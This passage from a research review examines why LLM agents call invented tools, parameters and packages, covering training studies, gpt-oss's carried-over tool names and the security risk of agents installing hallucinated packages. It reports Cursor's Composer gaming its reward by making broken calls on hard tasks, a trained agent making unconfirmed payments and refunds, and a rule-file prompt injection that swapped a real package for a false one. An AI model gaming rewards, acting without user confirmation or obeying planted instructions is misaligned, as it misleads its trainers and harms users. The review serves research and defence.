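The models did far worse on successful calls that change several fields at once. When a call should change five fields, none of the seven models got the new state right more than 4% of the time, though GLM-5 still produced the correct reply in 90% of these cases. An agent would see a normal confirmation while the simulated database was wrong. Scoring based on that database can fail an agent that did everything correctly.

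Scoring can also be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues suggest using Gecko for reinforcement learning, with a language model judging whether the agent completed the task. In their test, this judge correctly classified 87.5% of failed attempts, so one failed attempt in eight would have earned a reward. The figure was the same for agents using real and simulated tools, so strict tools alone would not fix the problem.

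### Effects on trained agents

A simulator that accepts invented names could cause a model to keep or learn the habit of inventing them. These comparisons test simulators rather than trained agents, so they are not evidence that this has happened.

Three of the projects did train models and report better results on outside benchmarks. After training on Firefly, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40% to 60% on file-system tasks that run on real servers. SynthTools improved three small models on every benchmark that Castellani and colleagues tried, and Lee and colleagues report gains of up to 50% on AppWorld, where programs execute the agent's calls. If the trained models had invented many more tools or parameters, these scores would probably have been lower, since such calls tend to fail when a program runs them.

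But a model can improve overall and still invent more names in unfamiliar software. These three simulators also reject at least some malformed calls, so their results don't show what happens when an agent trains on tools that accept every call.

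## Training experiments that compare invented tool calls before and after reinforcement learning

Post-training can make a model much more likely to call tools that don't exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tool tasks, and its error rate on requests for missing tools rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. Training on arithmetic problems without tools also raised the rate, so lenient training tools cannot be the only cause. The study did not vary how strict its training tools were, so it can't show whether leniency adds to the problem.

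### How SimpleToolHalluBench works

Yin and colleagues built a test called SimpleToolHalluBench from 349 tools in an existing safety benchmark. The tools cover areas such as transport, finance and healthcare, and ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each one. Two people reviewed the requests and removed any that a model could partly answer from general knowledge, which left 296 tools and 592 requests.

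In the no-tool condition, the user names a tool, for example by asking the model to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`, but the model has no tools. In the irrelevant-tool condition, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has one tool that cannot do it. In one example, a user wants a car rerouted because of roadworks, but the only tool updates the car's sensor calibration.

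In both conditions, the right response is to tell the user that the necessary tool is missing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the answers and counts one as a hallucination if the tested model uses the missing tool, claims that it exists, tries to build a substitute or answers the question directly. Explaining how the user could call the tool if they have it does not count as a hallucination. Yin and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and agreed with the vast majority.

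These rules cover more than invented names, so neither rate measures how often the model makes up a name itself. In the no-tool condition, the user supplies the tool's name, as in *Refusing the Impossible*, and the model only has to go along with it. In one published example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pretends to run the restaurant tool and invents a result, an address in "Foodville, USA". In the irrelevant-tool condition, calling the sensor tool counts as a hallucination even though that tool exists.

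### Training on tool tasks and on arithmetic

The first experiment reproduced ReCall, a method that trains a model to reason between tool calls. Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tasks that each required several tools, running its calls in a sandbox and rewarding successful outcomes. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and found that both error rates rose as the model got better at the training tasks.

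They then trained the same model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Both error rates rose again as the model's arithmetic improved.

Another experiment tested whether reasoning was responsible. Two training runs used the same tool tasks, reward and settings, but only one required the model to write out its reasoning before acting.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Errors with no tool | Errors with an irrelevant tool | Score on practice tasks |
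|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After training without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After training with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is linked to reasoning more than to reinforcement learning in general. However, the run without reasoning learned much less, gaining 0.06 on the practice tasks compared with 0.23 for the run with reasoning. Slower learning may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the no-tool error rate rose by 1.1 points for each 0.01 gained without reasoning and by 2.4 points with it. Comparing checkpoints with the same practice score would be a fairer test.

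Training with reasoning made the model much worse at noticing when tools were missing, but only slightly worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, a test of basic instructions, fell from 62.4 to 59.8, and its score on the harder ComplexBench fell from 60.8 to 59.4. The model got better at using tools that were available, and its score on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool use, rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

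To look for an explanation, Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after the arithmetic training, using a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for arithmetic problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. After the tool training, however, it fell by similar amounts for both kinds of input. Training can therefore raise these errors without mainly affecting the model's internal activity on tool requests.

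### Reasoning models and their plain counterparts

The trained model was small, but Yin and colleagues also tested eight pairs of released models, some of them very large. In the first two pairs below, the reasoning model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). The next two pairs each compare one model with its thinking mode off and on. The last four each compare separately released versions.

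| Model | No tool, plain | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, plain | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3 235B (2507) | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
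| DeepSeek 671B (V3 and R1) | 10.8% | 17.6% | 33.8% | 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in all sixteen comparisons, though some of the gaps are tiny. For example, Qwen3 8B's no-tool rates of 4.1% and 5.4% correspond to 12 and 16 wrong answers out of 296. The consistency is more convincing than any single gap, because eight independent coin tosses have only a 1 in 256 chance of all coming up heads.

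The pairs show that the problem exists in large models, but is much smaller than the jump to 90.2% suggests. They are also weaker evidence about cause than the training runs, since separately released models can differ in many ways besides reasoning. Even the thinking-mode comparison does not completely isolate the effect of reasoning, because in the irrelevant-tool condition Yin and colleagues gave reasoning models a slightly different prompt, which told them to think first and then call functions.

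### A test on which every call is wrong

SimpleToolHalluBench contains no request for which a tool call would be correct. A model that becomes more likely to call tools will therefore score worse, even if it still distinguishes suitable tools from unsuitable ones as well as before. ReCall training encourages tool use because every synthetic task requires tools and the model never earns a reward for declining to use them.

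A better test mixes requests that need a call with requests that don't. BFCL has prompts of both kinds, and its "irrelevance detection" score is the share of unsuitable requests for which the model makes no call. *Critical-State RL* (2026) describes a stricter BFCL task, in which the harness withholds a necessary function for one turn and then makes it available. A model fails this task if it always makes a call or always declines to.

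Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) point out in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that BFCL's irrelevance detection test counts any answer without a readable call as a correct refusal. Phi-4-mini scored 100% on this test because BFCL's software could not read any of its calls, and it scored zero wherever a call was needed.

### Does training need to reward declining?

Training that never rewards a model for declining could lead it to invent tool calls even when the tools have no faults. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this idea on mathematics in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, and all four became much less likely to say that a question had no answer.

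Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering those with "I don't know". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Yin and colleagues trained, this raised the refusal rate from 8% to 85% on unanswerable word problems and from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. The answerable questions in the tests were all mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also began refusing answerable factual questions.

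The remedy barely worked on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, whose refusal rate on the word problems rose from 0% to 4%. Results from the other three models suggest that reasoning training need not stop a model from declining to answer, as long as some of the training rewards declining. This may also explain the result of the arithmetic run in the Reasoning Trap study, because GSM8K problems all have answers and so training on them never rewards declining.

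*ToolRL* (2025) reports a contrary result for tool use. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and, like ReCall, required the model to think before acting, but irrelevance detection rose from 62.7% to 76.7%. The training data included examples that teach a model when to reply without a tool, and the reward checked every name.

If the correct call has one parameter, `status`, *ToolRL*'s formula gives a perfect call a score of 3. Adding the invented parameter `placeholder_late_only` lowers the score to 2. The training compared each call with a reference call, so it did not need to run the tools.

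The improvement did not hold for every model or training algorithm. PPO, which appears in the table, is an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Both used the same data and reward.

| Irrelevance detection | Before training | After GRPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 56.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 56.0% | 84.9% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.7% | 76.7% | 52.9% |
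| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.1% | 62.2% | 31.9% |

The 1.5B model's starting score may be high partly because the model couldn't write valid calls, since it got only 16% of BFCL's basic calls right before training. The 7B results are stronger evidence because, with GRPO, the model improved both at declining unsuitable requests and at calling tools when they were needed. Reinforcement learning with a reasoning step therefore doesn't always make this problem worse.

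Models can also start calling tools indiscriminately without reinforcement learning. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a model for formal mathematics that had almost stopped calling tools during its specialist training. They trained it to imitate 100 transcripts that all included calls to a search tool. Its accuracy on BFCL's standard calls rose from 4.6% to 83.8%, but its irrelevance detection fell from 95.8% to 21.7%.

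Chung and colleagues blame the lack of examples in which the model makes no call. Repetition may also have contributed, since training went through the 100 transcripts 128 times. Training once on each of 18,000 transcripts gave an irrelevance detection score of 49.2%, even though those transcripts also contained no refusals.

*ASTRA* compares reinforcement learning runs that differed only in the set of available tools. Models trained with only the tools they needed did not learn to reject irrelevant ones.

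The kind of refusal in the training data also matters. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B to imitate tool-use examples, and its irrelevance detection fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. Adding tasks in which the necessary tool was missing left the score at 75.0%. Adding near misses, in which the model had a tool on the right topic that couldn't do the job, raised it to 89.6%. But this version made 64 payments, cancellations or refunds in a simulated shop without the user's confirmation, up from 24.

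In The Reasoning Trap, neither tool-training run gave the model practice in declining to call a tool, yet the error rate when no tool was available rose by 6.6 points without reasoning and 55.4 points with it. The lack of practice therefore can't fully explain the results. Reasoning may amplify the effect, or it may have helped the model learn faster that calling tools is rewarded.

### Remedies and their costs

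Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model trained with reasoning. One was to add the instruction "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you", which reduced its no-tool error rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

Preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour one of each pair, worked better. The preferred answer used the tool if it was available and stated that it was missing if not. The no-tool rate fell to 55.8% and the irrelevant-tool rate to 71.4%, both still higher than before the tool training. But the score on practice tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of almost half the model's earlier gain.

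Preference training can also make a model worse at declining to call a tool, depending on the preference pairs. In Kovalenko and Redchych's experiments, it lowered irrelevance detection from 77.5% to 69.2%. The largest group of pairs in their data favoured a tool call over a stock refusal.

Some remedies look good only because researchers test them with familiar tool names. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds of corrective training on Llama 3.1 8B. With the original tools, the model picked a missing or unsuitable tool for 22.8% of requests before training and 13–15% afterwards. When the correct tool was replaced with an equivalent one under another name, training raised the error rate from 50.4% to 55–59%.

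Qi and colleagues measured argument errors separately. When they renamed the parameters, 24–28% of the calls that chose the right tool still had an invented parameter name or a wrong value. None of the remedies changed this by more than 1.5 percentage points. A single figure for "tool hallucination" could therefore fall while the rate of invented parameters stays the same.

### Do practice tools pass on their quirks?

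*Agent World Model* (2026) comes closest to comparing different kinds of tools used in training. It trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on the same tasks and toolsets, once with GPT-5 writing the tools' replies and once with tools that were working programs with their own databases. The table shows scores in BFCL's hallucination category, where higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training with GPT-5 as the tools | After training with working programs |
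|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 73.9 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |

Neither simulated tools nor working programs consistently did better. The largest drop came from training the 8B model with working programs, and the paper suggests that the cause was a reward for correctly formatted calls, which penalised refusals. These results are evidence against the idea that simulated tools always make models worse at declining. They provide little evidence about the effect of accepting invalid calls, because GPT-5 may have rejected most of them. It may even have rejected valid calls, as the documentation-only simulator did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

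*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, reports that one method did better on a set of office tasks after training on simulated tools than after training on real ones. The comparison measured task success but not invented calls.

There is more direct evidence that leniency does harm, but it concerns badly formatted calls. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) explains that if a harness corrects a coding agent's invalid call and the attempt then succeeds, training also reinforces the invalid call. Performance collapsed by the eleventh pass through the data under one common training recipe that did not penalise such calls.

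*Arctic-SWE* responded by ending an attempt with a score of zero as soon as it contained a badly formatted call. The check had to use the model's raw text because the program that extracts tool calls was silently repairing some of them. The same mechanism could reinforce invented names, although a formatting error such as a misplaced bracket is a different kind of mistake from a parameter that doesn't exist.

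*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) shows how closely a model can adapt to the tools it trains with. During reinforcement learning, the environment replied after every call. On one set of BFCL tasks that require several calls at once, the model's accuracy fell from 69.5% before this training to 0.5% after it. The model could still do the work, since it made the missing call on its next turn in 95 of the 96 cases the researchers examined. If a model can learn to wait for a reply after each call, it could plausibly also learn that any parameter name will work.

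### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies varies only the strictness of the tools. An experiment that did could start with a model that has had only pretraining. The researchers would first measure how often it invents names when the prompt includes a few worked examples of tool calls. A short round of imitation training would then teach it the tool-call format, and every later run would start from that checkpoint.

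The practice tasks could resemble the late-orders script, which needs a package and a call to a documented web service. In the strict runs, unknown tools, parameters and packages would produce the same errors as in the real systems, and only packages in a frozen copy of PyPI's list would count as existing. The lenient runs would use the same tasks, documentation and scoring, but invented names would work. An invented filter would return late orders, and a request for an invented package would install a stand-in written by a language model to do what the name suggests.

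With each kind of tool, half of the runs would include tasks that no available tool or package could do. These would make up one task in ten, and the model would earn its reward by reporting that the task couldn't be done. The other runs would contain only solvable tasks. Comparing the four combinations would separate the effect of lenient tools from the effect of never rewarding a refusal.

Every 100 steps, the researchers would test a checkpoint on real services that did not appear in training, both popular and obscure. They would look up package names in the live registry without installing anything. They would record four measures separately:

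- invented packages as a share of all packages named in the first draft
- invented parameters as a share of all parameters
- invented tools as a share of all calls
- how often the model reads the documentation before acting and corrects a call after an error

A test would need about 6,700 package mentions per checkpoint to detect a rise in invented packages from 4% to 5%, assuming a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and independent mentions. Claude Haiku 4.5 named about three packages for every four answers in Churilov's data, so at that rate each checkpoint would have to produce roughly 9,000 answers. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would need about 1,900 mentions per checkpoint.

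| Result | Cause it would favour |
|---|---|
| All runs keep the pretrained model's rate, which is highest for obscure software | Pretraining |
| The rate falls with strict tools but stays level with lenient ones | Lenient tools leave a pretrained habit uncorrected |
| The rate rises only with lenient tools | Lenient tools reward invented names |
| With lenient tools, the model first stops reading documentation and then invents more names | Lenient tools remove the need to check |
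| The rate rises with both kinds of tool, but only without practice in declining | Training never rewards a refusal |
| The rate rises by the same amount in all four combinations | Reinforcement learning itself, or the reasoning it encourages |

Training with lenient tools could raise the rate of invented parameters but leave the rate of invented packages at its pretrained level, and a combined rate could hide this difference. To test whether reasoning causes any increase, researchers could repeat the runs without a reasoning step and compare checkpoints that score the same on the practice tasks.

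Each combination would need several runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours on one graphics processor to train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters for 200 steps. At that rate, three runs of each combination would take about 1,800 hours, plus the time to run the tools. A university laboratory could run this experiment, although the result might not hold for much larger models.

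## Tool names carried over from training in released models

OpenAI's gpt-oss models sometimes call tools they haven't been given, and the same few names recur. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) argues that these are real tools from the environment in which OpenAI trained the models. If so, the models are repeating calls that worked during training.

### Tools that gpt-oss calls without being offered them

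OpenAI released gpt-oss for anyone to download, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It published strong scores for both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, but not the harness or most of the tools used to get them. The larger model's published score was 62.4%, but on the benchmark's public leaderboard it solved only 26% of the issues in a different harness. In the logs of that run, the model called `apply_patch` 860 times, although the harness did not offer that tool. `apply_patch` is a file-editing tool in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

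To look for other such tools, Mavrin took 651 passages of reasoning from agent logs and gave them to the smaller model without any tool definitions. These were the most common calls:

| Tool called | Apparent purpose | Share of passages | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `container.exec` | Run a command | 4.8% | 31 |
| `repo_browser.print_tree` | List the files in a folder | 3.4% | 22 |
| `repo_browser.apply_patch` | Edit a file | 1.2% | 8 |

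At least nine passages in ten led to none of these calls. OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss mentions a container tool, which fits the first name, but the evidence for `repo_browser` comes only from the model's behaviour. The passages may also have hinted at the tool names, since an agent often mentions a tool in its reasoning before calling it, and Mavrin doesn't report removing those names.

### How Mavrin recovered the parameters

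Supplying a missing tool requires knowing its parameters as well as its name. Mavrin used 240 targeted samples to find the likely arguments, then asked the model 160 times to list its `repo_browser` tools. The model listed more than 170 different names, most of which appeared in under 2% of replies. Mavrin compared these lists with the calls the model had made in 1,201 samples without tool definitions.

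| `repo_browser` tool | Share of replies listing it | Calls | Mavrin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print_tree` | 28.1% | 101 | Real |
| `search` | 34.4% | 11 | Real |
| `open_file` | 44.4% | 3 | Real |
| `apply_patch` | 2.5% | 8 | Real |
| `read_file` | 25.0% | 1 | Probably another name for `open_file` |
| `delete_file` | 8.8% | 0 | Invented |
| `write_file` | 7.5% | 0 | Invented |

Asking a model which tools it knows is unreliable. gpt-oss listed `delete_file` more than three times as often as `apply_patch` but never called `delete_file`. Mavrin's method is also unreliable for rarely called tools, because the counts for `open_file` and `read_file` differ by only two calls.

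Mavrin next told the model to call each tool by name and recorded the arguments. All 108 calls to `print_tree` included `path`, and 99% included `depth`. For `open_file`, 78% of calls included `line_start` and 72% included `line_end`. When the model described the tools in words, it added three to ten plausible parameters to each, such as `encoding` and `case_sensitive`. Mavrin discarded these parameters, which the model never used in a call.

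The regularity of the calls suggests that the model was trained to make them, but doesn't prove it, because `path` is an obvious guess for a tool that lists folders. `line_start` is better evidence, since `start_line` would have been just as natural.

### What happened when the tools were supplied

With the tools defined, the model called `print_tree` on 98.6% of prompts that asked it to explore a project, up from 29.4% without them. Calls to `search` rose from 3.8% to 58.8% on search prompts, and calls to `open_file` rose from 1.2% to 21.2% on prompts about reading code. Variants such as `read_file` and `list_files` disappeared once the three main tools were available. This is more informative than the increases, because any model should call a tool more often when it is available.

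Mavrin also reports that the `apply_patch` failures stopped after the harness gained that tool. This is partly true by definition, since calls to it no longer counted as calls to a missing tool.

With the complete harness, the smaller model closely matched OpenAI's published scores on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 60.4% of tasks at high reasoning effort (OpenAI reported 60.7%) and 53.3% at medium effort (OpenAI reported 53.2%). The harness also used Harmony, the message format OpenAI designed for gpt-oss, while other harnesses convert messages to a more common format, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the tools. A run in Harmony with equally capable tools under unfamiliar names would have separated the two effects.

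### Other models moved to unfamiliar tools

Two studies in which the change of tools is known support the idea that models carry habits from one harness to another. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the file and search tools from its harness and left models to work through a command line. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, 66% of runs by Nemotron-3 30B ended after it called tools that the harness did not have. Its success rate fell from 13.5% to 3.4%. The 550-billion-parameter model in the same family did better without those tools, so a capable model can adapt.

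Fan and colleagues attribute the missing-tool calls to patterns learned in training, but they don't say at which stage. Pretraining may be enough to produce generic tool names. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) argues this for small models, which often ignore the tools provided and call plausible ones that don't exist. It proposes renaming the tools to match names already familiar to the model.

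*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) provides better evidence for later training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on simulated household chores, using 13 tools with names such as `Go` and `Take`. They then tested it on the same kinds of chores with five differently named tools that covered the same actions. The results depended on how much help the harness gave during both training and testing.

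| Help from the harness | Malformed calls with the new tools | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-line tool descriptions | 81.2% | 47.8 points |
| The same, plus a list of usable tools after each step | 75.1% | 45.2 points |
| Full descriptions, the list of usable tools and a note of what the agent is carrying | 4.3% | 17.3 points |

Malformed calls include bad arguments as well as missing tools. In the published examples, the model called `GoTo`, `GoToLocation` and `goto_dresser`, although the old name was `Go` and the correct tool was now `ReceptacleControl`. A habit from training can therefore produce names that appear in neither environment, and a search for exact matches, like Mavrin's, will miss them.

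In the harness with one-line descriptions, GRPO training also lowered the model's success with the five new tools from 13.5% to 2.7%. The training environment rejected any call that broke its format, so the model had learned calls that were valid during training. Lenient practice tools therefore can't explain the drop.

### Reports from users

Users have reported similar behaviour in ordinary applications, but in much less detail. A reply in *Receiving an unknown tool "browser"*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests that calls to a nonexistent `browser` tool are left over from training on old ChatGPT conversations. It quotes an instruction that OpenAI reportedly gave ChatGPT: "Do not attempt to use the old `browser` tool". If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI had reason to expect calls to a tool it had withdrawn.

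Three threads on the forum of Groq, a company that runs open models for customers, describe calls to unavailable tools:

- In *Tool calling errors on both gpt oss models*, a user removed a tool named `list` and found that the model still called it.
- In *Gpt-oss-120b ignoring tools*, a request to the smaller gpt-oss model supplied no tools, but the service stopped with an error because the model had called one.
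- In *Tool Calling Failures on Groq LLMs via Pydantic-AI*, a user says that gpt-oss calls tools that don't exist and blames Groq's platform.

None of the three mentions a tool from Mavrin's list. They show that gpt-oss calls missing tools in several applications, but not that it calls the same ones in each. The clearest match between harnesses is still `apply_patch`, which appears in the leaderboard logs.

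One person could not reproduce the `list` problem with a simple test. They suspected a caching fault if the tool was the user's own, or the model itself if the tool came from training. They suggested renaming the tool to something like `my_project_list`, which would be a good test because the model is unlikely to have seen that name in training. If the model still called the renamed tool after it was removed, the name must have come from a cache or the earlier conversation.

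### Could the harness be at fault?

A harness may fail to pass on the tool list or garble the messages around it, and gpt-oss is particularly vulnerable to these errors. *Errors in chat template compared to spec* reports that the prompt template for gpt-oss-120b differed from OpenAI's published specification, mostly around tool calls. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes runs that went well for a few tool calls, then ended early because the software treated a raw tool call as the final answer. Where the harness puts the tool list can also matter. Mavrin first defined the tools in the developer message, as OpenAI's documentation recommends, but the model did not call them reliably until Mavrin moved the definitions to the system message.

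Faults like these could explain why a model calls a missing tool, but they can't explain why it uses a name like `repo_browser.print_tree`. Mavrin left out the tool list on purpose, and that name still came up about 22 times. A lost tool list and a trained habit can easily contribute to the same failure, since a model that can't see its real tools may call ones it knows from training.

A model may also pick up tool names from earlier in the conversation, as with Kimi K2's calls to `img_gen` in the vLLM test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, faces this problem whenever a user changes models during a conversation. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, explains that Cursor tells the new model not to call tools that appear only in the history.

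Investigating a report therefore requires the full request and the model's raw output, before any software has interpreted it. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting tool calls* explains how to rebuild that output piece by piece. The Groq threads contain too little of this information to rule out a fault in the platform.

### Invented fields in a forgiving harness

One case fits the theory that lenient tools encourage invented parameters. In *Better Models: Worse Tools*, Ronacher (2026) investigated failures in the coding agent Pi, whose edit tool takes a list of changes, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and Pi rejected the calls. Older Claude models didn't add such fields. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the edit text itself was correct.

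Ronacher suspects the cause is training in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or something like it. Claude Code silently removes unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for real ones. If training used the same rules, it would not have penalized calls with invented fields.

The invented names varied widely, so the model was not simply repeating a field from Claude Code. Ronacher guesses that the model adds one optional setting to an edit because Claude Code's edit tool has `replace_all`, and that it makes up a name when the new tool has no such setting.

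Anthropic hasn't confirmed how it trains these models, and the new ones differ from the old in many ways. The failure also depended heavily on context, never occurring with a fresh, simple request but occurring about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's session. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from that session halved the rate. I find the explanation plausible, but testing it would require a training run with the repairs switched off.

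### When broken calls escape a penalty

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a different problem, which Cursor found while training its model Composer on real user sessions. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

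Made-up numbers show why discarding the calls was a mistake. Suppose that success scores +1 and failure scores −1.

| Task | Average score with a valid call | Broken call, if discarded | Broken call, if counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 90% success | +0.8 | No score | −1 |
| Hard, 10% success | −0.8 | No score | −1 |

Training discards attempts that contain a broken call, so it never rewards them. On the hard task, most valid attempts fail, so training keeps making them less likely, and part of the lost probability goes to broken calls. On the easy task, most valid attempts succeed, so training makes them more likely and broken calls become rarer. Counting broken calls as failures removes the advantage they have on hard tasks.

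The effect occurs only if valid attempts score below zero on average. In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero, so discarding broken calls before calculating the advantages should not produce the same effect.

Composer's broken calls came from a fault in the scoring, not from forgetting a tool's parameters. A model that had forgotten them should make mistakes whenever it used the tool, especially if the tool was unfamiliar. But Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's broken calls depended on its chance of success. They give no error rates, and hard tasks may also require more complicated calls, so outsiders can't check how strong that relationship was. They also don't say whether the broken calls used invented names or were just malformed.

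In the same training run, Composer learned another way to avoid a penalty, which was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This worked because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. The questions were valid, which supports the view that the reward caused both problems.

### Training and deploying in the same harness

Developers now try to prevent such mismatches by training a model with the tools it will use in the finished product. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in the same harness as the deployed model, with a copy of the company's servers running behind the tools. Cursor can deliberately depart from the production setup during training by checking arguments more strictly, to make the model more precise, and by removing some tools.

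OpenAI appears to do the same. The programmer Simon Willison quotes someone at the company who says that Codex models are "trained in the presence of the harness". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* strongly recommends that developers who build their own harnesses use its exact version of `apply_patch`, because the model was trained on that format. It adds that custom tools can also work but need more tuning.

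The practical solution for companies that offer models from several developers is to fit the harness to each model. Heule and Katz say that Cursor gives OpenAI's models a patch-based editing tool and Anthropic's models a tool that replaces exact text, because each was trained with that kind of tool. Either model can use the other tool, but it then needs more reasoning and makes more mistakes.

Running a model in a harness that uses the tool names from its training hides its habit of calling those tools but doesn't remove it. A model trained only with `apply_patch` may do well in Codex and still call `apply_patch` in harnesses that lack it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that training with fuller tool descriptions makes a model more adaptable, although the study used small models and simple tasks.

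### Why invented packages are different

So some tool names that seem invented belong to real tools from another environment. Pretraining alone would not readily explain calls to `repo_browser.print_tree` with consistent parameters, unless public text described that tool. It could more easily explain `search` or `read_file`, which any programmer might choose as names.

Invented package names probably have a different origin from carried-over tool names. A model may call the same few tools millions of times during training, but it chooses package names from registries with hundreds of thousands or millions of entries. Private packages installed on a company's training machines could carry over in the same way, but those names would appear only in that company's models, whereas all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names.

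## Coding agents that install packages after an import fails

An invented package name does little harm until someone tries to install it. A coding agent may try to install it within seconds, because a missing module stops its program and installing a package is the usual fix.

### From the import error to the install

Suppose the script for late orders imports `_sheetfixer_`, a spreadsheet library the model invented, and Python stops with `No module named '_sheetfixer_'`. The error contains only the import name, so the agent's obvious guess is to run `pip install _sheetfixer_` and rerun the script.

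If nobody has registered the package name, the install fails. Park (2025) gives an example in *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro. OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a web application that crashed, then recommended fixing it by installing a package that did not exist on PyPI.

An agent can use a failed import to correct itself. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026), a planted instruction made Claude Code replace numpy, a library for numerical work, with a false name. When the import failed, Claude Code went back to numpy.

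If someone has registered the name, the install succeeds. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) point out in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that pip can run a package's code during the install, through `setup.py`, when it builds the package from source. Code in a prebuilt package normally runs only when a program imports it, which happens when the agent runs the script again. In either case, a hostile package's code runs almost immediately.

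### Why the import error misleads

A `No module named` error has several possible causes, and installing the import name is the right repair for only one of them.

| Why the module is missing | Right repair | What happens if the agent installs the import name |
|---|---|---|
| The library isn't installed, and its two names match | Install it | The script works |
| The package has another name, as with `cv2` | Install `opencv-python` | The install fails |
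| The package has another name, and a different package uses the import name, as with `tabula` | Install `tabula-py` | The agent gets the wrong package |
| The module comes from a company's private package | Get access to the private registry | The install fails, or the agent gets a public package with the same name |
| The model invented the library | Rewrite the code | The install fails, or the agent gets a stranger's package |

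In ordinary code, differences between import names and package names may cause more of these errors than invented libraries. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) checked the imports in 1,134 pieces of code that models wrote for BigCodeBench tasks. Only `cv2` and `dateutil` were missing from PyPI, and both are import names of real libraries that PyPI lists under other names. But every model used the two names equally often, which suggests the tasks called for these libraries. A model that has to choose its own libraries may invent more.

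The `tabula` case is riskier than the `cv2` case because the install succeeds. *Names Can Hurt* lists `tabula`, `camelot` and `skimage` among the PyPI packages its detector flagged as lookalikes of better-known projects. Human developers also install such packages by mistake. Bagmar and Saraf cite about 1.8 million downloads in 30 days for `sklearn`, an outdated placeholder whose page has instructions to install `scikit-learn` instead.

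### Trend Micro's comparison of agents and plain models

Park's study for Trend Micro tested whether coding agents invent fewer packages than plain models. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the danger it describes.

A language model was told to write 100 web-development tasks that required several Python libraries "created in the last 12 months". Eleven plain models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted them. Park then took the ten tasks with the highest rates of invented names and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Cursor had three add-on servers, which looked up current documentation, searched the web and helped it break tasks into steps.

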